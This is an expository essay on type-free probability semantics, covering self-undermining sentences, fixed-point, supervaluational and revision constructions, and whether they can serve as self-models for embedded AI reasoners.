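# Whether type-free probability semantics can supply usable self-models for embedded AI reasoners

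## Reasoners that have beliefs about their own beliefs

A type-free probability semantics is a set of rules for deciding which sentences are true in a language whose probability symbol applies to every sentence, including sentences that contain the symbol. Logicians built such rules to handle statements like "this statement has a probability below 1/2", and took most of their tools from earlier work on the liar paradox, which concerns a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Such statements also matter for designing an AI system that predicts its own behaviour, or that predicts someone who is predicting it. It is unclear how much these rules can help with that design, because most such semantics are not computable and leave some sentences without a settled probability.

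*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an example modified from one by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is so bad at acting that she seems that way only if she really does lack it. As a result, she gets the promotion exactly when her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. A colleague who knew this rule and Alice's degree of belief could predict the outcome with certainty, and Alice has the same information as soon as she knows her own degree of belief.

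Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certain disbelief) to 1 (certain belief). Credences are usually required to satisfy probabilism, which Carr states as three axioms in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. No credence is negative. A proposition that is true in every possible world under consideration has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences in a sentence and its denial add to 1, and that logically equivalent sentences have the same credence.

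Alice can put 0.3 on getting the promotion and 0.7 on not getting it without breaking any axiom. She runs into trouble when she also knows the boss's rule and her own credence.

### Self-models

An embedded reasoner like Alice is part of the world she models, so her own beliefs and acts are among the facts she must predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and her own decision is one more fact about it. The best-known formal theory of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent like Alexei. AIXI considers every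 computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so it cannot appear inside any of them.

Emmy needs a self-model, the part of a reasoner's beliefs that concerns its own beliefs, computations and acts. One reason to give an AI system a self-model is that other agents will form beliefs about the system, and it cannot predict those agents well without taking their beliefs about it into account. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can also use its self-model as evidence about similar agents. For example, two copies of one system in a prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate, whereas classical game theory predicts that both will defect.

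Another reason is that planning by searching through a tree of possible future actions takes a lot of computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces this search with a self-model working together with a model of the environment. Self-AIXI remains uncertain about its own strategy even as it chooses each action.

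The self-models in both papers are mainly about actions, but Alice's problem is about credences. Stating it in general requires a language for beliefs about beliefs.

### How a sentence can depend on its own probability

Formal work on rational credence normally uses a typed notion of probability, which applies only to propositions that do not themselves involve that notion (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022, *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*). One can add a second probability symbol for statements about the first, a third for statements about the second, and so on. A type-free probability predicate replaces all these symbols with a single one, P, that applies to every sentence. This lets one express more. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which generalises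 over everything Billy might believe.

The price is that sentences like Alice's turn up without any boss to create them. The construction takes four steps.

1. Give every formula of the language a code number, as Kurt Gödel did in his incompleteness proof. A statement about a sentence can then take the form of a statement about a number.
2. Treat editing as arithmetic. In particular, let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code m and putting the number n in place of its variable.
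3. Write the formula F(v): "the sentence with code sub(v, v) has a probability below 1/2". This formula has a code number too. Call it k.
4. Put k in place of v. The result, F(k), is the sentence "the sentence with code sub(k, k) has a probability below 1/2". But sub(k, k) is the code of what one gets by putting k into the formula with code k, and that is F(k) itself.

The usual name for F(k) is π. The general result, that for any property the language can express there is a sentence equivalent to its own having that property, is the diagonal lemma. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough to prove the equivalence:

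π ↔ P(π) < 1/2

So π is an undermining sentence, one that is true exactly when its own probability is below 1/2. It is also called the probabilistic liar, a name that slightly overstates its resemblance to the ordinary liar sentence, which leads to contradiction whether one calls it true or false. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a close relative of π, about the credence of an agent called Annie, and notes that it can be true without contradiction. It is true, for example, if Annie's credence is 0.2.

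### The conflict with introspection

A contradiction does follow once the reasoner knows its own credences. Introspection is the principle that a reasoner is certain of what its probabilities are. The positive half says that if P(φ) is at least r, the reasoner gives probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is at least r. The negative half says that if P(φ) is below r, the reasoner gives probability 1 to the statement that it is below r. Campbell-Moore proves, by checking every probability π could have, that no assignment of probabilities satisfies both halves together with the probability axioms. This holds even for a program that can read its own memory.

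Suppose first that P(π) is at least 1/2. By introspection, the reasoner is certain of this, so by the axioms it gives probability 0 to the denial, "P(π) is below 1/2". That denial is provably equivalent to π, and equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, so P(π) is also 0, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose instead that P(π) is below 1/2. By introspection, the reasoner is certain that P(π) is below 1/2. That claim is again equivalent to π, so P(π) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

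There are no other cases. A reasoner that started with a credence of 0.3 in π and kept recomputing it from its knowledge of the last value would go to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, without end. The rule has no fixed point, meaning no assignment of values that it leaves unchanged, because the threshold is sharp. If Alice's boss instead made her chance of promotion equal to one minus her credence, a credence of exactly 1/2 would be correct, and she could hold it with full self-knowledge.

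In a related result, Cieśliński and colleagues show that a minimal axiom system for type-free credence becomes inconsistent if one adds positive introspection, the principle that whoever is certain of something is certain of being certain of it. Adding negative introspection also makes the system inconsistent. The converse of positive introspection, that whoever is certain of being certain of something is certain of it, can be added consistently. Their result about positive introspection is limited, because the proof relies on every added axiom itself receiving probability 1. The principle might therefore still be true of some reasoner that is not certain of it. Campbell-Moore's argument rules this out, because it shows that no function from sentences to numbers can represent such a reasoner's credences.

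Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish news that one of your faculties is unreliable from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers, and they prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably take oneself to be. Campbell-Moore reports that, on their view, Alice should not believe the boss's rule, however good her source, because a rational agent never learns that her considered opinions tend to be wrong. This is hard to accept, since Alice may have excellent evidence for the rule. The reply is not available for π, because the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic. The argument requires only that the reasoner give both sides of the equivalence the same credence, not that it believe the equivalence.

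Michael Caie treats the conflict as a reason to doubt the probability axioms. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational agent should suspend judgment on the probabilistic liar. Paul Christiano and colleagues weakened introspection so that the reasoner is certain only of open intervals that contain its probabilities, not their exact values. Campbell-Moore keeps the idea behind introspection but restates it with a truth predicate. In her semantics, some sentences have a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

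### A sentence that supports itself

The opposite kind of dependence causes a different problem. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand. In Campbell-Moore's threshold version, you will do the handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2, so "I will do the handstand" is a self-supporting sentence. The diagonal lemma yields a purely arithmetical sentence with the same property.

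The earlier argument also applies to the yoga student. If your credence that you will succeed is at least 1/2, you know that it is, so you know you will succeed, and your credence must be 1. If it is below 1/2, you know you will fail, so it must be 0. Both 0 and 1 are consistent, but a credence of 0.7 is not, because on noticing it you would have to move to 1. Alice has no stable credence, while the yoga student has two, and the probability axioms don't determine which to hold.

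The choice is harder in Carr's original version, which has no threshold. There your credence in success becomes the chance of success, so every value from 0 to 1 is consistent. Greaves takes it as intuitive that only 0 and 1 are rationally permitted in such a case, because only they are sure to match the truth perfectly. Carr disagrees, and thinks that if your credence in success, given what the teacher tells you, was 0.5 beforehand, you may rationally stay at 0.5. They agree on every fact about the example, so more self-knowledge would not settle their disagreement.

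### What a usable self-model has to do

Alice and the yoga student fail to get what they need in different ways, and a machine in their position could fail in still other ways. A self-model is usable if it passes five tests.

1. *A consistent assignment exists.* There must be some way to give values to the sentences in question that respects the reasoner's own rules. The handstand passes. π fails if the rules are the probability axioms plus full introspection, so a self-model that covers π has to relax something.
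2. *A limited reasoner can compute or approximate it.* Emmy is smaller than her world. An assignment that exists only as a mathematical object, with no procedure that gets near it, is no use to her as it stands.
3. *It is enough to choose an act.* Suppose Alice must decide today whether to accept a job elsewhere. A self-model that puts her promotion somewhere between 0 and 1 may not tell her what to do. Too much self-knowledge can also fail this test. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is certain it will not take some action gives that action probability 0, and a calculation of what would follow from taking it then divides zero by zero.
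4. *It stays correct once the agent has acted on it.* Alice may read a credence of 0.2 off her self-model and conclude, correctly, that the promotion is hers. But a reasoner that draws this conclusion no longer has a credence of 0.2, and the promotion goes with it.
5. *The reasoner can revise it on evidence.* The standard rule is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in X is the old credence in X given E. Alice might hear that she is getting a new boss, who promotes only confident people. Her undermining sentence has then become a self-supporting one, and the self-model has to follow.

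A self-model can pass the first test and fail all the rest, and much of the disagreement about type-free semantics arises because theorists have different tests in mind. One view is that the semantics should serve as a design standard, specifying the answers a self-model ought to give, which engineers then approximate. The main candidates for this standard are partial fixed points, which give some sentences a range of probabilities, and revision sequences, which repeatedly recompute the probabilities. This view is a reconstruction. Campbell-Moore argues that a formal language should be able to express sentences like π, and she expects the work to matter to formal epistemology and philosophy of science. She mentions AI only to report that Christiano's group believes self-referential probabilities might have a role in its development.

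Others may hold that bounded learning makes the semantics unnecessary, based on *Logical Induction* (2016). The paper describes a logical inductor, a computable process that prices mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains from it while risking only a limited amount. The error in its beliefs about its own prices shrinks towards zero. Given a series of sentences that are each true exactly when their price on a certain day is below 80%, it learns to price them so close to 80% that traders cannot tell which side the price is on. These theorems are in the paper, but the inference that they make the semantics unnecessary is a reconstruction.

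The approach that Meulemans and colleagues build on lies between the two. It uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about whether the output probabilities of programs exceed a given threshold, even when those programs can consult the oracle themselves. The oracle may randomise its answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Meulemans and colleagues claim that agents with such an oracle can predict one another consistently, and they propose these agents as a possible gold standard for embedded multi-agent learning. Treating their theory as a compromise between semantics and bounded learning is again a reconstruction, not their own claim.

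## How fixed-point and revision semantics treat self-referential probabilities

π has no stable probability as long as that probability must be a single number, classical logic holds inside the probability symbol, and recomputing the number must leave it unchanged. Logicians who worked on the liar paradox faced a similar conflict about truth, and they escaped it by giving up one or another of these demands. In 1975 Saul Kripke described a method that lets some sentences go without a truth value. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger, working independently, later kept every sentence true or false but let the verdicts change from stage to stage. Campbell-Moore adapts both ideas to probability.

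A fair coin helps show how the resulting constructions differ. Each has to handle π, but it should also handle an ordinary sentence like H, "the coin lands heads", and mixtures such as "π and H".

### Worlds with probabilities over worlds

Most of the constructions start from a collection of possible worlds. Each world fixes all the facts that involve neither truth nor probability, such as how the coin lands. Each world also has a probability distribution over all the worlds, which represents what the reasoner believes if that world is actual.

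A model of the coin needs two worlds, one for heads and one for tails. In each world, the reasoner gives weight 1/2 to both worlds. The probability of H is the total weight of the worlds where H is true, which is 1/2. Because the distribution is the same in both worlds, the reasoner is also certain that P(H) = 1/2, so she has the kind of self-knowledge that caused the contradiction with π.

The same method does not work directly for π, because it requires knowing in which worlds π is true, and that depends on P(π), the number to be found.

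### Settling sentences stage by stage

Following Kripke, Campbell-Moore starts with every sentence unsettled and then settles sentences in stages. A sentence settled as true at one world can be settled as false or left unsettled at another. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" are the "strong Kleene" rules, which come from the logician Stephen Kleene.

- A sentence that mentions neither truth nor probability settles at the first stage, in line with the facts at each world.
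- "A or B" becomes true as soon as either part is true, and false once both parts are false. "A and B" becomes true once both parts are true, and false as soon as either is false. "Not A" has the opposite value to A, and is unsettled if A is.
- "P(A) is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where A is already true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where A is already false weigh more than 1 − r, because A can then no longer reach r.

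The lowest probability a sentence could have is the weight of the worlds where it is true, and the highest is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is false. Suppose there are three worlds, each with weight 1/3, and a sentence is true at one, false at another and unsettled at the third. Its probability could then be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so the claim that it is at least 0.3 is true and the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false. The claim that it is at least 0.5 is unsettled, because it depends on the unsettled world.

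Later stages never undo earlier verdicts, because each verdict rests only on what has already been settled, and settling more sentences cannot remove that support. The set of verdicts can therefore only grow, and since the set of worlds and sentences is fixed, it must stop growing at some point, though this may take infinitely many stages. The result is a partial fixed point, where applying the rules again changes nothing but some sentences still have no verdict.

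In the coin model the process ends with these values:

| Sentence | Heads world | Tails world | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | true | false | 1/2 |
| π | unsettled | unsettled | [0, 1] |
| π and H | unsettled | false | [0, 1/2] |
| π or H | true | unsettled | [1/2, 1] |
| π or not π | unsettled | unsettled | [0, 1] |

π would become true if the worlds where it is already false weighed more than 1/2. It would become false if the worlds where it is already true weighed at least 1/2. At the start both weights are 0, so neither condition holds, and nothing that happens later changes this. Starting with a guess about π would not help either. Both worlds have the same distribution, so π must have the same status in both. If it were true in both, the worlds where it is true would weigh 1, and the rules would also make it false.

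The reasoner can have definite and correct beliefs about a sentence that contains π, although π itself never settles. "π or H" becomes true in the heads world at the first stage, because H is true there. The heads world has weight 1/2, so at the next stage "the probability of 'π or H' is at least 1/2" becomes true in both worlds. One stage later the reasoner is certain of that sentence.

Several classical laws fail. "π or not π" and "π and not π" should have probabilities 1 and 0, but both have the whole range from 0 to 1. Splitting a sentence into cases can also lose information. H is classically equivalent to "H and π, or H and not π", but the longer sentence is unsettled in the heads world, so its range is [0, 1/2], while H has probability exactly 1/2. These failures occur because the strong Kleene rules evaluate a compound sentence only from the status of its parts, so two unsettled parts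 are treated alike even if one is the negation of the other.

Other laws hold in a modified form. For any two sentences A and B, the lower ends of their ranges add up to the lower end for "A and B" plus the lower end for "A or B", just as with ordinary probabilities. The upper ends obey the same law. For π and H, both sides of the equation equal 1/2 for the lower ends and 3/2 for the upper ends. Campbell-Moore shows that the lower and upper values are each probabilities in a generalised sense, relative to a logic weaker than classical logic.

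#### Turning the partial fixed point into a classical model

Campbell-Moore gets her semantics from the three-way division by adding a final step called closing off. "P(A) is at least r" is true in the final model if the construction settled it as true, and false otherwise. The resulting model is classical, so every sentence is true or false, and "π or not π" is true.

The construction never settled "P(π) is at least 1/2", so in the final model that sentence is false and its denial is true. In Campbell-Moore's formal language, π is equivalent to that denial, so π is true. But "π is true" is false in the same model, because the truth symbol also covers only what the construction settled. The verdict depends on the sentence's wording too. She defines "P(A) is below r" as a positive claim about the probability of "not A", and the construction leaves this claim unsettled for π as well. An undermining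 sentence built from "is below 1/2" rather than "is not at least 1/2" comes out false.

Closing off also lets her keep a form of introspection. Her version of the negative half begins "if *it is true that* P(A) is not at least r". In the final model, P(π) is not at least 1/2, but the sentence saying so is not *true*, because the construction never settled it. The principle therefore does not apply to π, and no contradiction follows. It applies to H and to every other sentence that the construction settles, and it holds in the coin model without exception.

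Sentences that support themselves allow more than one fixed point. If nothing is settled at the start, "I will do the handstand" stays undetermined, like π. If it starts out true everywhere, or false everywhere, the rules preserve that value. The fixed point reached by starting with nothing settled is the least one, and all the others agree with it on everything it settles.

### Sets of probability functions

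The strong Kleene construction loses the connection between π and "not π" because it evaluates them separately. A supervaluational construction keeps this connection by using several complete classical assignments at once.

Let p be a function that gives every sentence a number at every world. If one uses p to interpret the probability symbol, every sentence is simply true or false at each world, including π. One can then recompute the probabilities. The new probability of a sentence A at a world w is the weight, according to w, of the worlds where A came out true:

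Θ(p)(w)(A) = m_w{v : A is true at v when p interprets P}

Here m_w is the distribution that belongs to w, and Θ is the recomputing rule. Because of π, Θ changes every function p in the coin model. Campbell-Moore therefore applies Θ to a set of functions, recomputing each member and collecting the results. A set is stable if the results form the same set, even if Θ turns one member into another.

The simplest case is a model with one world. There, as before, recomputing P(π) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the set {0, 1} is stable.

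In the coin model, the stable set also contains two functions, as far as π and H are concerned. One gives π probability 1, "π and H" probability 1/2, and "π or H" probability 1. The other gives them probabilities 0, 0 and 1/2. Both give H probability 1/2, and both give "π or not π" probability 1, because each is an ordinary probability function. The values for "π and H" and "π or H" are the end points of their strong Kleene ranges, but the set also rules out combinations that the ranges allow, such as π having probability 0 while "π and H" has probability 1/2.

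A stable set can contain values other than 0 and 1. In a case that Campbell-Moore takes from Michael Caie, a basketball player attempts a free throw. With probability 0.9, she makes it if and only if her credence that she will is below 1/2. With probability 0.1, she makes it regardless. A credence below 1/2 gives a recomputed value of 1, and a credence of 1/2 or more gives 0.1, so the stable set is {0.1, 1}.

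The credal set as a whole has to be the reasoner's state of belief, so {0, 1} does not mean that the reasoner has one of these two credences in π and we don't know which. Campbell-Moore rejects that reading because neither value would be acceptable alone. The function that gives π probability 1 comes from recomputing the one that gives it 0, so it gives the sentence "P(π) = 1" probability 0. It is therefore wrong about itself, and so is the other function.

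Campbell-Moore also reports a challenge to this answer from Jack Spencer. If the reasoner's state is the whole set, an introspective reasoner ought to be able to recognise that it is. We would then want a language that can talk about credal sets, and the conflict with introspection could return there. Campbell-Moore leaves the problem open, and it is a serious one for a construction meant to describe self-knowledge. The set {0, 1} is stable under a rule for recomputing single-valued functions, but this does not show that the reasoner can also describe her own set correctly.

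#### Whether the sets should be convex

Many theorists who use credal sets require them to be convex, which means that if two functions are in the set, every weighted average of them is too. The set {0, 1} is not convex, since it leaves out the numbers between 0 and 1.

The usual argument for convexity is based on betting behaviour. The prices at which someone will buy and sell bets reveal only the lowest and highest values in her credal set, so we cannot use them to tell a set with a gap in the middle from one without. The argument is weaker if the bets can be conditional, that is, called off unless some condition holds, because such bets can reveal more. Campbell-Moore does not rely on conditional bets, since conditional probability has its own problems in this language.

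There are also reasons to drop convexity that are unrelated to self-reference. Suppose you think two coins are independent and have the same probability of landing heads, either 0.2 or 0.8. The probability of two heads is then 0.04 or 0.64. An even mixture of these two probability functions gives each coin a 1/2 probability of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of 0.34 rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. The mixture therefore treats the coins as dependent, although both original functions treat them as independent.

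Campbell-Moore's main objection is specific to stable sets. In the one-world model, recomputing can only produce 0 or 1 for π. Filling in the gap adds values like 0.3, which are mixtures of 0 and 1 but do not result from recomputing any member of the set. One can still use the convex set for other purposes, but it lacks the feature that made the original set a solution.

#### Reasoning about someone else's credal set

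The same method applies when one reasoner forms beliefs about another. In Campbell-Moore's example, Owen knows that Ann's credal set for heads is {0.1, 0.9}. The sentence "Ann's credence in heads is not at least 1/2" is true on the value 0.1 and false on 0.9, so Owen's credal set for the sentence is {0, 1}. His beliefs about Ann are accurate, but they are imprecise because her credence in heads is. This happens even though neither of them has said anything self-referential, and even if Owen knows how the coin landed.

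#### Whether stable sets exist for the whole language

Campbell-Moore proves that a stable set always exists, using the fact that a larger set of functions has a larger set of results. But the empty set is also stable, and the proof does not rule out that it is the only stable set. For some models, it is the only one if one considers every sentence of the language at once.

A sentence that the philosopher Vann McGee devised in 1985 shows why. Its probability version, γ, is equivalent to the statement that at least one of these claims is false: γ is certain, it is certain that γ is certain, and so on through every finite number of layers. In a model with one world and the standard whole numbers, a sentence is certain after recomputing exactly if it was true under the previous probability function.

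1. Suppose γ is false under some recomputed function. Then every layer of certainty holds, so under the previous function γ was true and every layer held as well. But if every layer held there, γ was false there. This is a contradiction, so γ is true under every recomputed function.
2. Each member of a stable set comes from recomputing another member, which comes from another in turn, without end. By step 1, γ is true under all of them. It follows that every layer of certainty holds under every member.
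3. But then γ is false under every member, which contradicts step 1.

Therefore, no function can belong to a stable set in this model. This doesn't affect {0, 1} as a treatment of π. Suppose there are finitely many worlds and a finite stock of sentences whose truth depends only on the facts and on the probabilities of sentences in the stock. Recomputing can then produce only finitely many assignments to the stock, so the assignments must eventually repeat in a cycle, and the functions in that cycle form a stable set. However, no single stable set covers every sentence.

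Kripke's supervaluational method is less exposed to this problem. It starts from one partial assignment, takes every classical completion of it, and settles the sentences that are true on all of them. It does not require each completion to result from recomputing another. Campbell-Moore worked with sets directly to avoid limiting which credal sets are possible. She returned to the approach in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, which uses indeterminacy to find belief states that do not undermine themselves.

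### Recomputing without a fixed point

Whereas a stable set needs an endless chain of predecessors, a revision sequence needs only a starting point, from which we compute each later stage in turn. Each stage is a complete classical interpretation, which the next stage need not preserve.

Hannes Leitgeb worked out a version for probability in 2012. The probability of a sentence at a given stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. Suppose that P(π) starts at 0. Then π is true at stage 0, and its probability at stage 1 is 1 out of 1. This makes π false at stage 1, so at stage 2 it has been true once in two stages, and so on:

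| Stage | P(π) | π at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 1/1 | false |
| 2 | 1/2 | false |
| 3 | 1/3 | true |
| 4 | 2/4 | false |
| 5 | 2/5 | true |
| 6 | 3/6 | false |

From stage 2 onwards, P(π) is exactly 1/2 at each even stage and 1/2 − 1/(2n) at each odd stage n. It therefore converges to 1/2, even though the truth value of π keeps changing.

#### Stage ω and beyond

The finite stages give 1/2 in this case, but some sentences need more than the finite stages. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) gives the example of the claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on for any number of repetitions. If the extension of "true" starts empty, only finitely many of these repetitions hold at each finite stage. The general claim is therefore false at every finite stage and has a frequency of 0, although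 it is plainly correct.

The sequence therefore continues past all the finite stages to stage ω, then to ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Stage ω is a limit stage, with no immediate predecessor to recompute from, so it needs its own rule. Traditionally, it must keep any definite value that the earlier stages reached and then never changed. This rule doesn't determine P(π) at stage ω, because P(π) never stays at any one number.

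*Limits in the Revision Theory* (Campbell-Moore, 2019) develops in detail a better rule, which lets the limit stage inherit other properties too, as long as they are closed. A property is closed if a series of assignments that have it cannot converge to one that lacks it. For example, "P(A) is at most 1/2" is closed, but "P(A) is below 1" is not, because the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on are all below 1 but converge to 1. For any margin, however small, P(π) eventually stays within that margin of 1/2. Being within a given margin of 1/2 is a closed property, so P(π) must be within every such margin at stage ω, which means it is exactly 1/2 there.

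The rule also covers relations between sentences. If the probabilities of A and "not A" have always added up to 1, they still do at the limit. Satisfying the probability axioms is a closed property, so it also carries over to the limit without a separate requirement.

The value 1/2 is not a fixed point. At stage ω, "P(π) is at least 1/2" is true, so π is false. But stage ω assigns "P(π) is at least 1/2" a probability of only 1/2, which is 1 minus the probability of π. The reasoner in this model therefore has a credence of 1/2 in π, but only a 1/2 credence that her credence in π is that high. Revision preserves the probability axioms here but not introspection.

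In Campbell-Moore's extension past ω, the counting restarts after each limit stage. π is false at ω, so its probability at ω+1 is 0. The probability then goes through 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on, and is 1/2 again at the next limit stage, ω·2. This repeats at ω·3, ω·4 and beyond.

In the stages leading up to ω·ω, which comes after all of these, P(π) never settles near 1/2, because it falls to 0 after every limit stage. But each time it is more than 0.01 away from 1/2 for fewer than fifty stages. A property is nearly stable if, from some point on, it fails at only finitely many stages after each limit stage. If limit stages inherit all closed properties that are nearly stable, P(π) is 1/2 at ω·ω as well. If they inherit only those that are strictly stable, other values such as 0 or 1/3 are possible. Campbell-Moore uses near stability in her thesis but, for simplicity, strict stability in her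 paper on limits.

Because the count restarts at each limit stage, there is only one stage to count immediately afterward, so every sentence has probability 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore lists this as a feature that a better definition should remove.

#### Why limit stages leave a choice

The frequencies for π converge, but those for other sentences need not. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence δ that is true if its probability is below 0.4 and false if its probability is above 0.6. If its probability is between these values, δ keeps the truth value it had at the previous stage.

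While δ is true, its frequency rises until it passes 0.6 and δ becomes false. The frequency then falls until it drops below 0.4 and δ becomes true again. Starting from a probability of 0, the frequency is above 0.6 at stage 6, below 0.4 at stage 11, above 0.6 at stage 18 and below 0.4 at stage 28. The swings take more and more stages but never stop. Because each new stage has less weight than the one before, the steps become smaller, and the frequency comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0.4 and 0.6 infinitely often.

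At stage ω, the closed properties require only that the probability of δ lie in the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Since δ is available in every such sequence, there are infinitely many permissible choices at every limit stage. The proof that a suitable stage exists does not identify one, because it uses a theorem equivalent to the axiom of choice, which guarantees that something exists without giving a way to find it.

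Campbell-Moore and colleagues define probabilities beyond stage ω differently. They take finite samples of stages from anywhere in the sequence, rather than counting from the last limit stage, and work out how often a sentence is true in each sample. A sentence has probability r if its frequency is close to r in enough of the samples, where an ultrafilter determines which sets of samples count as enough. This avoids restarting the count at each limit stage, but the probabilities can still depend on which ultrafilter is chosen.

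They also study when these probabilities satisfy Leitgeb's Probabilistic Convention T, the principle that a sentence A is exactly as probable as the sentence "A is true". Under this principle, the ordinary liar must have probability 1/2. The liar is equivalent to "the liar is not true", so its probability is 1 minus the probability that it is true, and the principle makes those two probabilities equal. There is no parallel argument for π, because π is about its probability, not its truth. π cannot be stated in their language, which has a symbol for truth but none for probability.

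#### The coin in a revision sequence

Leitgeb's frequencies give H probability 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, rather than 1/2, because the facts about the coin stay fixed throughout the sequence and H has the same truth value at every stage. Campbell-Moore and colleagues accept this limitation for their own version and call the quantity semantic probability, to distinguish it from credence and chance. They suggest that it may still be linked to credence, for example by a requirement that a reasoner's credences be weighted averages of semantic probabilities.

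To model credences, Campbell-Moore reintroduces the worlds. At each stage, the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it was true at the previous stage, as in the supervaluational construction. H now has probability 1/2 from stage 1 onwards. But π is true in both worlds, then false in both, and so on, so its probability no longer converges and instead repeats the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1.

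The value of P(π) at stage ω then depends on which properties the limit must inherit. "P(π) is 0 or P(π) is 1" is a closed property that holds at every finite stage. If all such properties carry over, P(π) must be 0 or 1 at stage ω, and either is allowed. This may seem arbitrary, and one might think that a value that alternates between 0 and 1 should average out to 1/2.

A Banach limit gives that result. It assigns a number to every bounded sequence, including those that do not converge. The Banach limit of a sum is the sum of the Banach limits, and dropping the first term of a sequence does not change its Banach limit. Dropping the first term of 0, 1, 0, 1, … leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so both have the same Banach limit. They add up to the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, …, whose Banach limit is 1, so each has Banach limit 1/2. By the same reasoning, "π and H", which alternates between 0 and 1/2,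 gets 1/4.

Banach limits also make Convention T hold at limit stages, which the stricter rule prevents. In a one-world model, the liar and the sentence "the liar is true" alternate in opposite directions, so their probabilities sum to 1 at every stage after the first few. The stricter rule preserves this relation, and since both values must be 0 or 1, they can't be equal, which violates Convention T. Campbell-Moore prefers the stricter rule because so many good consequences follow from a single requirement. Someone who cares more about Convention T would choose Banach limits, and the finite stages give no basis for choosing between the two.

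### What each construction keeps and gives up

The table below shows what the constructions say about the same sentences. For revision sequences it gives the values at stage ω.

| Construction | π | H | π and H | π or H | π or not π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | [0, 1] | 1/2 | [0, 1/2] | [1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Supervaluational | {0, 1} | 1/2 | {0, 1/2} | {1/2, 1} | 1 |
| Revision by frequency, if the coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
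| Revision over worlds, all closed properties | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 1/2 or 1 | 1 |
| Revision over worlds, Banach limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Only the strong Kleene construction gives up classical logic inside the probability symbol, but it handles infinite collections of sentences better than revision does. If the distributions over worlds are countably additive, so are the resulting probabilities. Countable additivity fails at the limit stages of Campbell-Moore's revision sequences. There, a version of McGee's sentence with "true" in place of "certain" leads to an infinite list of claims that each have probability 1, while the statement that at least one of them is false also has probability 1. The ordinary probability axioms allow this because they only cover finitely many sentences at a time.

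Only revision semantics gives π a single number. The supervaluational construction keeps both 0 and 1 in one state of belief, whereas a revision sequence that inherits all closed properties must take one or the other. The single number is less informative than it looks, since it can be 0, 1/2 or 1 depending on the rules for recomputing it and for handling the limit.

Fixed-point constructions are better than revision sequences at singling out one interpretation. The strong Kleene construction has a least fixed point, which contains only what the rules settle without any initial guess. Among stable sets, the natural choice is the largest, which always exists, at least for finitely many sentences, because combining stable sets gives another stable set. For the handstand, the largest stable set is {0, 1}, and each of its two values is also stable alone. There is no such natural choice among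 revision sequences, and two of them can agree at every finite stage and still give δ different probabilities at stage ω.

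## The case for using the semantics as a design standard

The semantics gives little help to a designer who wants a single probability for π, because some constructions assign it 0, 1 or 1/2 and others give only a range. The argument for using the semantics anyway is that a system that reasons about its own beliefs will encounter sentences like π whether or not anyone planned for them, so its designers need to specify how it should treat them. Such a specification can be useful even if no program can compute it, as long as it preserves the principles designers want and gives a limited reasoner rules to follow. This argument draws mostly on Campbell-Moore's work on the strong Kleene construction.

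### Generalising about one's own beliefs

Suppose Emmy, the agent inside her own environment, wants to check her beliefs. She should find that all tautologies (sentences true by logic alone) have probability 1. She might also want to record that some of her credences are neither 0 nor 1. Both statements generalise over every sentence in her language, and Campbell-Moore argues that the two usual ways of keeping self-reference out of a language also make such generalisations hard to express.

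In a typed hierarchy, each probability symbol covers only the sentences of lower levels, so no single symbol covers all tautologies. The alternative is to treat probability as an operator, which attaches to a sentence to form a longer one, as "not" does. An operator language can express "it is probable that it is probable that it will rain", but it has no variables that range over sentences. Emmy could replace the claim about tautologies with an endless list of axioms, one for each tautology. She can't do this with "some of my credences are not extreme", because that claim does not commit her to any particular example.

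A real machine has only finitely many credences at any time, so for a snapshot of its own memory it could join the possible examples with "or". This doesn't work for credences it has yet to form, or for those of another reasoner whose memory it can't inspect.

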